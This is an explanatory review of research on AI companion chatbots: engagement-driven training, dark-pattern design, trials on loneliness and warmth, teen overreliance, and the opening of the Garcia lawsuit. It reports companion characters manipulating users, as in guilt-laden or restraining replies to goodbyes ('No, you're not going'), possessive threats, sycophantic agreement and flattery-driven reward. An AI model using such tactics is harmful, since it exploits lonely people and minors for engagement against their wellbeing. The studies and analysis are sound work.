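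Nie and colleagues did not use such predictions directly in reinforcement learning, only to help choose training examples. They found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, and they compare this to OpenAI's sycophancy problem. Version 12 of their own model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons judged by the reward model trained on user conversations, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and the model overused emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

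These safeguards are designed to protect engagement, so they protect users only when harmful behavior also reduces engagement. They can catch a model that floods people with emojis because people use it less, but might miss one that makes people feel guilty about leaving if those people stay. Meta runs separate safety checks on its characters and models, and the characters also became much better at following their written descriptions. But Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' well-being, and neither of Meta's accounts examines whether the trained models treated vulnerable people differently, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

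### What is known about other companion companies

Chai has kept this approach since 2023, and screen time is still one of its stated goals. It also lets outside developers submit models for users to try on its Chaiverse platform, and pays cash prizes based on engagement.

Much less is known about how Character.AI and Replika train their models. Nie and colleagues call the two companies' methods "opaque". The "data flywheel" that investors saw at Character.AI could have trained a model to stay in character, to avoid replies that users regenerate, or to keep people talking. Two hours of use a day is consistent with any of these. The claim that Character.AI trained its models to prolong conversation is therefore an inference from its incentives and from what Chai and Meta did. The inference is reasonable, but a published reward function would be much stronger evidence.

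## Which design features build attachment and discourage leaving?

Anyone who downloads an app can see its features, even if the company keeps its training methods private. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, first as a new user and then as a subscriber. They recorded 276 dark patterns, which are designs that steer users to act in the company's interest and against their own. The annotators disagreed about 23 of these, often over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

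The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* help show how people respond to what the apps do, which that count doesn't measure. The researchers interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had already posted publicly about their companions, and those who shared chats chose the excerpts, so their stories are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

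### Features that make the bond feel real

Memory makes users feel known. One woman's BIMOBIMO companion brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier, which she took as a sign that he cared. A Replika user grew fonder of her companion as the app adapted to her, until "she became more than a tool". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, warns that remembering shared history can deepen emotional bonds, and advises companies not to use it to create dependency. Companies can also use memory to sell upgrades. Paradot told Rauh and colleagues' test user that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade pitch when the user clicked to see them.

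Characters also express feelings. Rauh and colleagues found 171 humanlike features across the five apps, and more than a third of them implied that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states. Characters typically claimed a connection with the user very soon after the first message.

In the interviews, these feelings often turned into demands. When a woman who used the app Maoxiang said good morning and told her companion that she loved him, the companion would repeatedly ask whether she meant it. A man who used ChatGPT as a companion told it that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he dropped his complaint to ask what was worrying it.

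In the most alarming case, a Character.AI character became possessive and threatened to kill himself when a woman tried to break up with him. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from anything Character.AI intended. The threat still frightened the woman enough to put her off AI relationships.

Constant agreement is a less obvious way to build attachment. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) concludes that agreeableness seems central to sustaining addictive reliance, particularly among people in intimate relationships with chatbots. When the BIMOBIMO user admitted that she gave up easily, her companion called retreating "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust his judgement more and asked for it more often. When her parents opposed a trip to a concert, he told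 her they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't.

An autistic Kindroid user had a companion who claimed that he was autistic too and that his family disliked him for it. The user felt that this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A shared background can comfort someone and keep them subscribed, and it isn't obvious that this user would be better off with a character who argued with him.

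There is less evidence about voice. The Kindroid user had wanted to quit, but went back because the characters wave and their mouths move when they talk. Another man preferred Nomi to Replika because Nomi's photos looked like a normal person. In both cases the attraction was at least partly visual, and neither study compared a speaking companion with a text-only one. Voice quality also varies, and one reviewer complained that Linky's voice sounded robotic.

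### Features that bring users back

Linky sent a test user dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Both Linky and Paradot reward users with in-app currency for turning notifications on. Some notifications continue the character's story. After a woman told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend and then travelled to see him, she received notifications in which the character asked why she was with someone else and told her, "I could be better."

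Follow-up questions also discourage users from ending a conversation. A man told his companion on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that her words had cheered him up. This was a natural place to stop, but the companion asked him to describe exactly how he now felt. General assistants also prompt users to continue. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) shows ChatGPT ending an answer with a teaser about something it could reveal next.

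Other features come from mobile games. Replika has a streak that rewards users for logging in every day for a week, and they can spend the rewards on clothes for the character or furniture for its room. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users see the prices each time they collect it. It also has "gacha" games, in which users spend in-app currency to draw random cards of varying rarity. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character.

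Some apps charge for intimacy directly. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint about Replika in which a user received blurred "romantic selfies" that they couldn't view. The character suggested that the two of them might upgrade to the paid version together someday. On BIMOBIMO, the woman's companion would get angry and block her, and winning him back took so many messages that she used up her free daily allowance and had to pay for more. The company may not have planned these quarrels to increase sales, since a dramatic character and a message limit would produce the same result by accident.

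Users want many of these features, and daily rewards are common in apps. Unlike ordinary games, companion chatbots tie the reward, the notification and the paywall to a character that the user may love.

### Seeking comfort and feeling responsible

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) distinguishes two reasons people might keep returning to a companion. Attachment is the tendency to seek comfort, when upset, from a figure who seems reliable, and caregiving is the tendency to comfort someone else who seems upset. Ingrid the innkeeper appeals to attachment when she says there is always soup for the user, and to caregiving when she says the inn gets lonely at night.

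Psychologists look for four signs of attachment: people stay close to the attachment figure, feel distress at separation, turn to the figure for comfort, and use the relationship as a secure base from which to explore the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though he considers the evidence for the secure base the weakest. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. He attributes the strength of the bond to a rare combination of features. A companion is always available, can discuss a user's day, and doesn't judge, whereas a pet can't hold a conversation and a friend is sometimes judgmental or unavailable.

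A character that seems hurt makes leaving harder, because the user loses a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need them. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". It could keep a person talking after they have stopped enjoying the conversation, because feeling responsible for the character doesn't depend on getting anything out of it. The Maoxiang user's mornings fit this description, since she kept swearing that she loved a companion who never believed her. She also suggested that an emotionally invested AI might need companionship more than its user does.

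People can feel responsible for even very simple machines. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners knew it wasn't alive but looked after it anyway. People also stay loyal to a pet partly because it needs them, and no one thinks the pet is cheating them. Unlike a pet's real hunger, though, a companion chatbot's loneliness is text that a company can change.

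De Freitas's account makes two untested predictions. Strengthening users' attachment to a chatbot should make its displays of distress more effective at keeping them in the conversation. And if caring for an AI displaces human contact, users' feelings of responsibility should help explain why, even after accounting for how much comfort they get from it. He suggests that adolescents may be especially susceptible, as may older people who have lost family or pets.

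So far, there is little evidence for the caregiving half of the theory. De Freitas cites an audit he helped conduct, which found that popular apps display distress when users try to leave. The audit shows that the apps make such appeals, but not that users stay because they want to care for the chatbot. His experiments on the same appeals found no sign that guilt kept people talking.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

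That audit comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the most detailed study of any single feature. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all by searching three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

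About 13% of the pooled conversations ended with a goodbye, though the share passed 50% in some of the longest ones. The researchers take this as a sign that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but a long conversation also gives any phrase more chances to appear. None of the data came from Replika, Character.AI or the other large companion apps, where goodbyes may be more or less common.

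For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the replies, with almost perfect agreement.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
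| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The often-quoted overall rate of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Each of the five apps' figures is based on 200 replies and has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so PolyBuzz and Talkie are effectively tied, as are Replika and Character.AI.

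The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- Premature exit (34% of manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the character.
- Pressure to respond (20%) puts questions to the user that demand an answer.
- Fear of missing out (16%) holds out a reason to stay, such as a selfie or a secret.
- Restraint (13%) describes the character holding on to the user or refusing permission to go.
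- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) carries on as if the user hadn't said it.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic is also the mildest, and many friends would say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Even if every reply that used it were excluded, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still fall into the other categories.

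The audit covered only four exchanges, so it can't show what happens after months of conversation. A character that knows the user well might make more personal appeals, or it might accept the goodbye because it has learned when the user usually goes to bed. The audit does show that an app can produce such lines almost from the start.

### Do manipulative goodbyes work?

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments. The paper reports 3,300 US adult participants, though the final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4. They then had to say goodbye, and the software sent one of six replies at random. After that, they could leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

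In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary company's app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments, which used slightly different neutral replies.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
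| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye. The headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to messages sent after a fear-of-missing-out reply, and seems to count the increase over the neutral goodbye rather than the total. The multiple is large because hardly anybody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half.

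Participants rated how they had felt when the reply arrived, and the researchers tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it with the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement.

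The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out line with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both durations. It raised curiosity but did not change enjoyment.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some pushed back, including one who replied to the emotional-neglect line, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But 43% were polite. One person told the pleading chatbot that it had been more than enough, and another offered to come back after 8 p.m. when the chatbot described holding them by the arm.

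Politeness towards a chatbot that seems upset looks a lot like caregiving, even though the guilt scale detected nothing. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt may need a longer relationship than a single paid session with an unfamiliar chatbot. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they were tired or had somewhere to be, so real users might be harder to keep in the conversation.

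Another weakness is that the neutral reply closes the conversation, while the manipulative ones give people something to respond to, most obviously the promise of "one more thing". Many people would answer "What is it?" out of habit. The experiments didn't include a friendly question such as "What are you up to tomorrow?", which might have kept people talking for nearly as long.

The risk to the company depends on the tactic. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond made people more inclined to quit and to warn others about the app, while fear of missing out and premature exit did not. Fear of missing out is therefore the most tempting tactic for a business, since it held people longest without making them want to cancel. However, participants were rating an imaginary app and had no subscription to cancel.

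De Freitas tells Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In the ratings, participants found the fear-of-missing-out line more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't bother them enough to make them leave. A newer abstract for an April talk, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. Teaching users to recognise the manipulation might therefore help a little.

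*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cited the study as a preprint in September 2026, so it had apparently not yet been published in a journal. The closest thing to an independent check is a small test by Rauh and colleagues, who told the five apps they studied that the user was about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi answered, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user. Replika and Linky asked for reasons. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies, and only Replika was also in the original audit, but they show the same behaviour in other products.

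### Where do these lines come from?

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether companies write such replies into their instructions, train models towards them or simply fail to remove them. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could have learned them from scenes in which lovers beg each other to stay. The replies could also come from how users write their characters. The audit used popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as jealous would be expected to object when a user leaves.

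Character creators can't account for all the manipulative replies, because Replika supplies its own companion and still replied manipulatively to 31% of farewells. The audit only weakly supports the other obvious explanation, training for engagement. Chai, which trained its models to prolong conversation, had the lowest rate of the five apps. Its reward models may have favoured other ways of keeping people talking. The researchers also accessed Chai through a programming interface, which may not have behaved exactly like the app.

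Intent matters for assigning blame, but it matters less to a user who is trying to end a chat. Rauh and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern whether or not it was intended as one. Joshi and colleagues point out that manipulative behaviour differs between platforms, which suggests that companies' choices affect it even when nobody planned the manipulation.

Flourish is the clearest example of such a difference. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, which makes a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium add-ons at the time. But it also offers a single wellness companion instead of a cast of fictional lovers and villains, so the audit can't separate the effect of its business model from the effect of having no such characters.

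## Do companion chatbots help or harm their users, and who is most at risk?

A design that keeps people talking harms them only if the extra conversation leaves them worse off or takes time from something better. Randomised trials lasting up to a month have mostly found little average effect on loneliness or well-being. Surveys of regular users more often link AI companionship with lower well-being, but lonely people are more likely to look for a companion.

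### Short trials of companion use

Short experiments have found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness. In one by De Freitas and colleagues, it helped about as much as talking to another person.

PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial in which researchers randomly split 120 severely lonely college students into two groups, one of which regularly used Replika for psychological support and help with their studies. The researchers concluded that Replika can alleviate loneliness. However, the students using Replika followed a detailed plan that had them regularly share how they were feeling, so the result may not carry over to someone who downloads the app and chats whenever they like.

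A trial that De Freitas describes was less encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. On average, the companion made no difference to loneliness, social health or human relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. This counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive, though a chatbot picked by researchers may be easier to stop using than a character the user has chosen.

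Metko, summarising research by Li and colleagues, reports that a chatbot may lift mood immediately, but human relationships are better at reducing loneliness over time. All these results would be consistent if companions do relieve loneliness but only briefly, or if they help severely lonely people and do little for everyone else, who have less loneliness to relieve.

### The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial

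In the best-known trial of chatbot use and loneliness, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

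Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

### A month with a warmer or colder model

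Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects its users. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a method that works like a dial. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a list of numbers, v, that shifts the model towards relationship-seeking behaviour, such as showing emotion, claiming life experience and expressing interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

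new activations = original activations + λ × v

At λ = −1 the model's replies are cold and formal, at 0 they are normal, and at +1 they are the most relationship-seeking. Setting λ controls this behavior more precisely than a written instruction does, and users can't override it through conversation.

The main trial included 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census. Each talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

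The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
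| Reliance on the model | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, while social health combines loneliness and social connectedness. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The margin of error for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.05 would move an average person about two places in a ranking of 100. The trial therefore rules out all but a tiny average effect of warmth on emotional health at this level of use.

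The warmer, relationship-seeking versions lost much of their appeal over the month. They were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank too. Participants grew sadder about conversations ending, especially with these versions, even as they felt less understood.

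Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting from the chatbot rose over the month while their enjoyment fell. They describe this as continuing to want something while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists know from addiction. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed these signs. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11.

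"Dependency" is a strong word for these results. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and plenty of people feel a bit sad when a pleasant routine ends. But the comparison between warm and cold models was randomised, so the warmth probably caused some of the extra attachment. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

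A month of conversations on emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than a month of conversations about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy discussions helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, so Kirk and colleagues interpret the difference as a missed benefit rather than direct harm. That comparison is less reliable because the study did not randomly assign people to the single-conversation group.

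Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of around λ = 0.5 and fell at the highest setting, perhaps because users are put off by a chatbot that talks effusively about having had a childhood. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and put the median 2025 model at 0.28. Ordinary assistants are therefore already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

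The main limitation is the short exposure, since twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total only 1.7 to 3.3 hours over the month. An active Character.AI user who spends the two hours a day the company reports would exceed that in two days.

### What Character.AI users report

Surveys can reach people who use companions much more heavily. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words. Even among people who had chosen a different main purpose, 46.8% used such terms.

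Someone who mostly plays adventure stories but has grown fond of one character could honestly tick "entertainment" and then write "friend". A company that asked only about users' main purpose would miss most of these relationships.

A subset of 237 participants also shared 4,664 chat sessions. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. The participants chose which chats to share, and a language model sorted them by topic, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what happens on the platform.

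People who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being than others who used the platform equally intensively (coefficient −0.48). The link also appeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions (−0.32) or from their chats (−0.27). It was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more, but these differences were statistically significant only when companionship was measured by stated main purpose. The evidence that heavy companionship use is especially harmful is therefore weaker than the evidence for the basic link.

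Intensive use in general was associated with *higher* well-being (coefficient 0.27). The intensity scale covers time spent, the number of characters, emotional connection, and how far the chatbots are part of the user's day, so an enthusiastic hobbyist would score high. The positive link disappeared among the participants who shared their chats.

### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

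Suppose 100 students struggle to make friends at university, and each scores 8 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10. They all install a companion chatbot and talk to it every night, which lowers their scores to 7. Another 100 students settle in easily, score 3 and never install one. A later survey would show that companion users are 4 points lonelier than the rest, even though the chatbot made every one of them less lonely.

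The survey results would be the same if the companion users had started at a loneliness score of 5 and the nightly chats had raised it to 7. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know how lonely the students were before they installed the app and how they would have fared without it.

Lonely people do seem to seek out companion chatbots. In a study of student chatbot users that De Freitas cites, 90% were lonely, far more than in comparable groups of students. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. In Liu and colleagues' survey of regular companion users, however, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), social network size and problematic use were relevant. The users ranged from a group that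 was dependent but socially fulfilled to one that was lonely but used companions only moderately.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports on repeated surveys of the same 2,000-plus adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later felt more emotionally isolated, according to a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and some may then become lonelier, but the evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness comes from that single question.

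The other year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Use tended to persist and become more personal. A year later, people who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, used them more for companionship and confided in them more.

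Intensive use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly. People who used the chatbots a lot at the start tended to still use them a lot a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their initial well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which explained much of the difference in well-being. This fits the idea of displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with friends.

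The finding also fits other explanations, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the spring may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because the friend left. The effects are also small. A starting intensity one standard deviation higher was associated, through continued use, with well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

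The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but those who dropped out may differ in ways that nobody measured, which limits the correction. The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which more intensive users had higher well-being.

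### What users say they gain

Many users describe benefits that these averages don't capture. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support at least weekly. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued having someone or something to talk to immediately, without judgement and at low cost. Some also found talking to the assistant helped them put their feelings into words.

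For several of them, the realistic alternative was getting no help. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost and used the chatbot to examine their thoughts. Another couldn't afford a $200 fee, or even the reduced rate they were later offered. A remote worker with few daily contacts relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". But one participant wanted a person to talk to, and said they wouldn't wish their position on anybody.

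Most of these people had friends or family but kept some troubles from them, because they didn't want to be a burden or the friend who always complains. A chatbot can't get tired of hearing about the same breakup. This helps on a bad night, but it also removes one of the usual reasons to stop going over a problem.

Participants also reported dependence and worried that the chatbot simply took their side, but they often kept using it because the alternatives were worse. The study included only people who were already regular users, so it leaves out those who tried a chatbot for support and gave up on it.

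The Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed similarly reported emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, but also excessive use, dependence and social withdrawal. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users even credit companions with easing suicidal thoughts. Users know best whether a conversation comforted them, but they are less able to judge how their year would have gone without the chatbot, whether they think it saved them or ruined their grades.

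### Overreliance among teenagers

Teenagers' own accounts come mainly from Reddit. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts about Character.AI in which the writer appeared to be between 13 and 17. They compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioural addiction:

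- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts or daily life.
- Mood modification: they use it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: they need more of it over time.
- Withdrawal: they feel bad without it.
- Conflict: it clashes with other parts of their life, or with their own wish to stop.
- Relapse: they quit and then return.

All six appeared in the posts. Conflict was the most common, with 18.9% of posts expressing frustration at the writer's own use and 12.6% describing Character.AI as taking priority over everything else. In 4.7% of posts, the writer had quit the app and gone back to it. One teenager skipped classes to use it, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in one week. Others wrote about losing sleep, missing meals or no longer answering the friend who had introduced them to the site.

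The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". The percentages therefore cover only teenagers who were already writing about a problem, and don't measure how common it is among teenage users. They also can't establish its cause. Many writers said they had started using chatbots during depression, a breakup or trouble at home, any of which could explain both the heavy use and the falling grades.

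Some of the same posts describe benefits. Teenagers wrote that they could tell a character things they had never told anyone, or create stories without having to write everything themselves. One was working on a fan manga based on a story made with the AI. Another, who had dropped out of school at 15 and seen countless therapists, wrote that everything changed after they found Character.AI.

Creative use sometimes became the kind that worried them. One teenager lay in bed skipping meals, absorbed in making stories with the characters. Another had given up drawing and writing fan fiction because all their ideas were going to the chatbot.

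### Overreliance in adults' conversations

Reading actual chats avoids some of the problems with self-reports. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated. They distinguished overreliance (how a person leans on the chatbot) from relational harm (a bad outcome linked to the relationship). At least three people read each history, looking for 14 overreliance behaviours and 35 relational harms.

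The researchers found at least one overreliance behaviour in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5%. Their definition of overreliance was broad and included sharing details of one's private life. Treating the AI as a genuine companion appeared in the most histories, and the paper's example is a user who asked a character about its "life as a spy". The researchers had already removed 41 histories that consisted only of role-play, but this user still sounds like they were playing along. Users said the AI removed the need to talk to other people in only five histories, and compulsively returned to it in one.

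The harms were mostly negative feelings, such as anger, distress and sadness, followed by dependence. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. Another user felt guilty for not spending enough time with a companion chatbot. Overreliance and harm often appeared together, but dependence counts as both, so some of this overlap comes from the definitions.

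Overreliance was also concentrated in a few histories. Only 9.8% of all user messages showed signs of it, and five of the 114 histories contained about 61% of those messages. An average over all users could therefore look harmless even if a few were in serious trouble.

### Who is most at risk?

**Minors.** The trials and surveys above concern adults or college students, so the evidence of harm to younger users comes mainly from personal accounts and individual cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. There are good reasons to expect minors to be at greater risk. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that teenagers are still developing cognitively and emotionally, and many of the teenagers they studied used characters in place of missing parents, friends or partners. Their posts show that some minors lose control of their use and suffer for it. It is unknown whether this happens to one teenage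 user in ten or one in a thousand, or how much teenagers and adults differ.

Research has fairly well established that people with fewer close relationships are more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but there is much less evidence that this use harms them more than others. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly and found that using chatbots for companionship had about the same link with well-being whatever the size of a person's social network. It did not seem to make up for having few friends or to make matters worse for people who had few.

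They did find that having friends made less difference to the well-being of intensive users, and suggested that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But the result could also mean that intensive use goes with higher well-being mainly among people who have few friends, as one would expect if chatbots helped them. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which interpretation is right.

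**People with mental illness.** The gap between how serious the harm could be and how much evidence exists is largest for this group. Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18.0% of the highly personal Character.AI conversations they examined, so people in crisis do confide in these characters. Vecchione and colleagues cite case research in which delusions and dependence built up over long conversations, and a theoretical argument that chatbots could feed the constant need for reassurance in anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. These are plausible routes to serious harm, but none of the trials above compared people with and without a diagnosis. Some of the people who describe the greatest benefits also have serious mental health problems.

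**Very heavy users.** Heavy use is the most widely reported warning sign, appearing in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the year-long Character.AI study and the teenagers' posts. The evidence linking heavy use to problems is moderately strong, though the first Character.AI survey suggests the opposite. It is much less clear whether heavy use causes the problems, because people who are distressed, isolated or bored have reasons to spend longer with a chatbot.

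These groups overlap, and a depressed 15-year-old with few friends who chats until 3 a.m. belongs to all four. A study that looks at each risk separately could underestimate their combined effect.

### Does longer use make people worse off?

Longer use often predicts worse outcomes, but studies differ on how strong the link is and sometimes on its direction. Showing that longer use causes those outcomes is harder still. The 21-day trial that assigned people to either daily chatbot conversations or word games found no harm on average. This is decent evidence that moderate use is safe for most adults over a few weeks, but it doesn't show what two hours a day for a year would do.

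No trial above assigned people to talk to a companion for hours every day, and an ethics committee might well object to one that did. Asking people to stop is easier. Zhao and colleagues report that deactivating AI reduces loneliness and increases social interaction, which suggests that some AI use harms people's social lives. Their result concerns AI in general, so giving up a companion could have quite a different effect, particularly on someone who would grieve for it.

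The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers the clearest evidence about engagement as a goal. After one conversation, their warm model had an 11-point advantage over their cold one, and a company comparing the two at that point would probably have released the warm model. After a month, most of that advantage had gone. Users were more attached to the warm model and more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

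## What happened in the cases involving minors?

The lawsuits over harm to children describe a few conversations in great detail. Most of the claims in the court papers are still allegations, because the companies settled the main family cases before trial.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied chatbots' goodbyes). Sewell had started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024.

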